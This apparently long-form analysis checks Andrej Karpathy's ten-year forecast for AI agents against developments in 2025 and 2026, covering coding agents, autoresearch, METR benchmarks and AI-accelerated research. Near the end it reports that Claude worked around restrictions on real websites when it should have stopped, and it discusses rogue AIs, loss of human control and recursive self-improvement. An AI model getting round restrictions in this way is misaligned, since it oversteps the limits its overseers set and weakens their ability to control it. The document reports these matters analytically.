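Karpathy accepted that AI helps to build AI, but denied that this was new. Compilers, code editors and search engines all made programmers faster, and programmers used the time they saved to make better tools. In that sense, he told Patel, an intelligence explosion had been under way for decades, and we see it in slow motion because we live inside it. Mowshowitz granted that one could look at it this way, but didn't see what followed from it. It implies little about dates, because a continuous process can still become very fast, and the people who expected a takeoff only needed progress to be fast, whether or not it was continuous.

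### Two per cent

The same belief in continuity led Karpathy to predict that AI would leave economic growth at about 2% a year. He had looked for the effects of computers and mobile phones in the figures for gross domestic product (GDP) and found none. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its effects arrived so gradually that they could not be distinguished from the trend. He expected AI to spread in the same way. In his view, AI would still contribute to growth, because economies need new technologies just to keep growing at their usual rate.

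Patel expected economic growth to jump, perhaps to 20% a year. At that rate an economy would be about six times its original size after ten years, compared with 22% larger at 2% growth. He argued that a true AGI is labour, which every company is short of, and that billions of capable artificial workers would invent things, start firms and find their own place in the economy, as talented immigrants do. Hong Kong and Shenzhen had managed decades of growth above 10% by bringing plenty of people to a backlog of opportunities.

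Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, and that they had replaced many clerks without disturbing the trend. The comparison is limited, because computers took over some of a clerk's tasks, while Patel was imagining a substitute for the whole person. Karpathy's main objection was that no such substitute would appear all at once. He expected systems that do some things, fail at others and enter society gradually, rather than the "God in a box" he said people assume.

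Patel's best example was the Industrial Revolution, when gradual change raised growth tenfold, from about 0.2% to 2%, without any one decisive invention. Karpathy replied, weakly, that he was a little suspicious of records from before that time. He said he was willing to be persuaded either way.

Another question was how much work an AI without a body could do. Karpathy guessed that 10% to 20% of the economy was pure knowledge work, the kind people could do from home. Mowshowitz cited a McKinsey estimate that knowledge workers made up 31% of American workers in 2010, and found it hard to believe that a machine able to do all their work would have so little visible effect.

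Karpathy came closest to naming a milestone when he discussed call centres. He expected their work to be automated early because it is digital, repetitive and divided into short calls. Even there, he expected AI to handle 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, who might each supervise five AIs. He also said he would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because companies that replaced their staff might have to hire some of them back.

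### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, had reached a similar view of the economy by a different route. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution. A "normal" technology in this sense can have major effects, but turning it into useful products and reorganising work around them take much longer than inventing it.

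Narayanan (2026) restated the case after another year of rapid progress in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul that July. He said AI was advancing very quickly in software engineering and in AI research itself. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expected the jobs of the future to be radically different.

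Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Karpathy expects AI to spread gradually and reasons from earlier technologies. But he expects the ten years to go mainly to fixing the agents, whereas they attribute the delay mainly to everything around the agents. If a laboratory solved continual learning tomorrow, Karpathy would have to shorten his forecast considerably, while Narayanan and Kapoor could leave theirs almost unchanged.

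Karpathy and Narayanan also treat self-improving AI differently. Narayanan says his framework applies "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Karpathy makes no such exception, because he thinks recursive self-improvement has been happening all along. Narayanan's position is safer because he at least says what would overturn it.

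Karpathy is gloomier than Narayanan about where AI is leading. Narayanan expects AI to amplify people, and urges researchers to set boundaries on the work they hand over to it. Karpathy told Patel that the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of understanding and control, as people layer automated systems everywhere and fewer of them know how the whole thing works. He pictured many competing AIs, with some going rogue and others fighting them off, which could happen even if growth stayed steady.

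Mowshowitz used "normal technology" to mean a world in which AI progress soon stalls, and thought it poor form to treat that as the baseline. The objection doesn't apply to Narayanan's argument, which allows capabilities to keep rising.

### From "a decade of work" to "won't work for a decade"

In a post the day after the interview came out, which Schwarz quotes, Karpathy called his timelines "5-10X pessimistic" compared with those at a San Francisco AI house party, but "still quite optimistic" compared with the views of a growing number of people who doubt or deny AI's progress. Mowshowitz invited readers to work out what the first comparison implies. If ten years is five to ten times the partygoers' estimate, they expect AGI in one to two years.

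Press coverage mostly emphasized the pessimism. Fortune wrote in a headline about AI agents that it would be "a decade before they even work". Karpathy had said that agents "just don't work" as hired interns, and that working through the problems would take about ten years. The headline combined these two remarks and left out that he was already using agents every day. The article itself was fairer, and quoted his wish for an agent that makes fewer assumptions, asks when it is unsure and helps him become a better programmer.

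The Economic Times put Karpathy's harshest word in its headline, *AGI is still a decade away, today's AI agents are slop* (2025). He said "slop" while complaining that the industry was pretending its coding agents were better than they were, perhaps to raise money. A few sentences later he said, "The models are amazing. They still need a lot of work." The newsletter Understanding AI reported both his suspicion about fundraising and his statement that he was "overall very bullish on technology".

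The most accurate headline was on Hacker News, where ctoth's post, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, stayed close to what Karpathy had said and drew more than 800 comments. People kept repeating "slop" for longer, partly because, as the podcaster Rob Wiblin pointed out, Karpathy reversed his view of agents only two months later.

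## How has the forecast held up since June 2025?

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents during a break in December 2025. In November he was still writing about 80% of his code by hand or with autocomplete and leaving 20% to agents. Within weeks, agents were writing 80% and he was making corrections. He described the switch in a post of 26 January 2026, which Peerlist quotes. A month later, in a post that Willison reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks".

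In the Sequoia conversation that April, Karpathy said the pieces of code the newest models produced "just came out fine", so he asked for bigger ones, and those came out fine too. Eventually he couldn't remember when he had last corrected one. According to *Karpathy: Agents End Human-in-Loop Coding and Research*, a summary of another interview, he had typed "not a line of code probably since December".

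Karpathy also had substantial complaints in January. According to The Decoder, he said the agents made subtle conceptual mistakes like those of "sloppy junior developers", acted on wrong assumptions without asking, and overcomplicated their solutions. The newsletter writer addyo suspected in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* that the 80% figure applied more to new and personal projects than to old codebases. Karpathy's experience is still good evidence about the models, because he has high standards and had found the models of little use only weeks earlier. It is weaker evidence about the average company, which has a lot of old code.

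### Has Karpathy withdrawn the ten years?

Karpathy's last known use of the ten-year figure was in October 2025. His best-known statements since then neither repeat nor withdraw it. His new habits don't imply a retraction, because he was already using coding agents every day in October, and the ten years referred to an agent that one could hire as an intern.

In April he told the Sequoia audience, "Right now the agents are like interns." He meant this as a limit, because an intern's manager still has to supply the judgment, taste and oversight, though the remark could be taken to mean that agents had passed his own test. He also didn't claim that agents could now learn on the job. Their inability to do so was one of the main faults he had expected to take a decade to fix.

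Two of his examples suggest how much was left to do. He had tried to get models to simplify microGPT, a tiny program that trains and runs a language model, but they couldn't do it however he worded the request. He compared the effort to pulling teeth. He also proposed a test for the services he had spent a week clicking through in 2025. He hoped a person would be able to tell an agent to "build MenuGen" and find the app working on the internet without touching anything else. But he saw no fundamental obstacle to models writing better code, and thought the laboratories just hadn't worked on it yet.

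Karpathy called the new way of working "agentic engineering". Unlike a vibe coder, an agentic engineer coordinates fallible agents without lowering the standards of professional software, and remains responsible for the result. Karpathy wanted employers to test for this skill directly, for example by asking a candidate to build a secure Twitter clone and then having ten coding agents try to break into it. His Iron Man suit analogy still applies, but the autonomy slider is set much higher than in June 2025. The programmer now supervises the specification and the plan, and leaves most of the details to agents.

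### Seven hundred experiments

Karpathy went further with autoresearch, a project he publicised in March 2026. It uses the training code from nanochat, on which agents had been little help the previous autumn, cut down to about 630 lines that run on a single graphics processor. In the announcement that Garry's List quotes, he said that the person edits the prompt and the agent edits the training code.

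The agent changes the code, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks the model's score. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards it and tries something else. It can run about 100 experiments in a night. Because each experiment trains for the same amount of time, the results are comparable even when the agent alters the size of the model, although the winning changes may suit only the kind of machine they ran on.

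Karpathy left an agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11% (Fortune, 2026). VibeCodeHQ adds that all the improvements carried over to a model with twice as many layers. Fewer than 3% of the experiments helped, but this hardly matters when a failure takes five minutes and nobody has to look at it.

Autoresearch takes the person out of the generation–verification loop by using a numerical score to check the agent's work. An agent can get by with a poor understanding of a program if it can test every guess, so this doesn't quite refute Karpathy's October claim that models are weak at unusual code. A person also chose the goal and the score. Still, Karpathy had given that weakness as a reason to expect AI research to speed up slowly, and here an agent was improving the training of a language model without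 supervision.

The method also works outside AI research. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of it on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old software for generating web pages from templates. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmark. Willison credited much of this to the project's 974 automated tests, which could catch changes that broke something. Using the method on a project without such tests would have been much riskier.

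On 19 May 2026 Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would work on pre-training, the large training runs that give the Claude models most of their knowledge, and help start a team that uses Claude to speed up that research. In June he wrote of Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap". He also described Claude's role as a team member as the third major redesign of how people use LLMs. These posts deserve a little more caution than his earlier ones because he was describing his employer's product.

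### How far has the slider moved?

Other programmers moved the same way. In March 2025, Cursor had about two and a half times as many people using Tab, its line completion, as using its agent. By February 2026, it had twice as many agent users as Tab users, according to *The third era of AI software development* by Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell. These user counts don't measure how much work each person handed over.

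Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) comes closer to that. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it hundreds of times. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stepped in when something looked wrong instead of approving every action. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

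The autonomy slider is further along inside AI laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Cursor and Anthropic both sell coding agents, so they have reason to publicise such numbers, and the amount of code is a poor measure of what it achieves.

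The most striking autonomous result came from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours (Live Science, September 2026, "Why would you ruin your career?"), which is about a century of work for one agent. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, so it is disputed how much of the idea the agents found by themselves. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to read the agents' work to know that it was correct.

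### From an hour and a half to a week

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates how long a task can be for the model to succeed half the time. When Karpathy gave the talk, the best model's figure was about 1.5 hours. In February 2026 it was 14.5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6.

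METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028.

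But a model that succeeds half the time has not reached 90% reliability, the first of Karpathy's nines. METR also estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 that was only an hour and three minutes, less than a tenth of the headline figure, and an 80% success rate is too low for most work that nobody will check. METR's measure is therefore better evidence of what agents can sometimes do than of what a company can rely on them to do.

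The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) warned that the version in use that March had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks had a very large effect on the results. The November update added much longer tasks, so comparisons across versions are approximate. Even so, a rise from an hour and a half to a week is far too big for the choice of tasks to explain.

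METR also tested models on work that a computer cannot grade. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Sayash Kapoor, whose view of AI as a normal technology resembles Karpathy's, was not surprised. The results fit Karpathy's explanation of jaggedness, that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer.

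### Is AI speeding up AI?

Karpathy assumed in his ten-year forecast that progress would continue at about its past rate. METR tested a similar assumption in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it unusual access. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

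The second conclusion is less secure than the first. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark progress, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result put events several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. He thought a naive extrapolation led to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could intervene. One year of faster progress at one company makes 2015 to 2025 a worse guide to the next nine years than Karpathy supposed, though it doesn't settle what those years will be like.

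Forecasters still disagree by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while the economics researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Karpathy's 2035 falls between the two. Even Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029.

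### More code, but not many more releases

If agents can write code this quickly, Karpathy's argument about the loop implies that checking that code should delay everything else. "AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review" (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (code changes submitted for review) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not increase.

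This is better news for agents than the title suggests, because we would expect more reversals if reviewers had been approving a lot of bad code. But reversal is a crude measure of quality, because programmers often fix a bad change with another change, and code that is merely bloated or hard to maintain can stay in place for years.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, September 2026, "AI boosts worker productivity"). Most of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing it. Review and testing probably account for some of this, and a heading in Willison's *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (2026) reads "The bottleneck has moved to testing". Deciding what to build and finding people who want it also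 take time, which better review and testing would not reduce.

Programmers who use agents heavily don't necessarily trust them. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu writes that an agent will do something that would get a person fired immediately, and that Luu's reaction is to act as if this were great and start a thousand more. Luu is joking, but running many agents despite their mistakes is sensible wherever tests can catch those mistakes easily.

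It is a bad policy when an agent can affect people outside the project. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped ("Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use"). Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company had good reason to watch its agents closely and still missed some of what they were doing, which is roughly what one would expect from Bainbridge's work on control rooms.

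### Taxis that phone for help

Self-driving cars, the example behind Karpathy's forecast, have also made progress since his faultless ride in 2013. Waymo's taxis gave about 14 million rides in 2025 with nobody at the wheel. They still sometimes needed human help, for example during a power cut in San Francisco that December. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars first sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe, and there were so many requests at once that answers were slow and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

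Waymo's remote workers answer occasional questions, so each can help many cars. This is probably a better model for supervising agents than having a person watch every step, but the blackout showed that many copies of the same system can need help at once. The comparison with driving has held up well as a warning that people remain involved long after a product goes on sale. It has been a worse guide to timing, since coding agents went from producing what Karpathy called "slop" to writing most of his code in about two months.

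### The forecast, claim by claim

The forecast runs to about 2035, so these verdicts cover only its first year and a half.

| Claim | Software | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 would not be the year of agents | **Undecided.** Coding agents were already useful, but Karpathy thought they only began to work properly in December, and nobody could yet hire one as an intern. | **Supported.** Even Mowshowitz, who expected faster progress, looked to 2026 for much value from agents outside programming. |
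| Successful products would be partially autonomous | **Supported.** Cursor and Claude Code both let users choose how much to hand over, and many still approve each step. | **Undecided.** Driverless taxis with remote helpers fit the claim loosely, and there is little evidence about office work. |
| People would stay in the loop for "quite some time" | **Supported so far.** People check less of the code themselves, except where mistakes are costly or tests are poor. | **Supported so far.** Models still do worse than people on tasks that need judgment, and taxis still ask for help. |
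| Full autonomy would take about ten years | **Undecided, but ten years looks too long.** Agents have gone from tasks of an hour or two to tasks of a week, though not reliably. | **Undecided.** Progress is slower where a computer can't check the result. |
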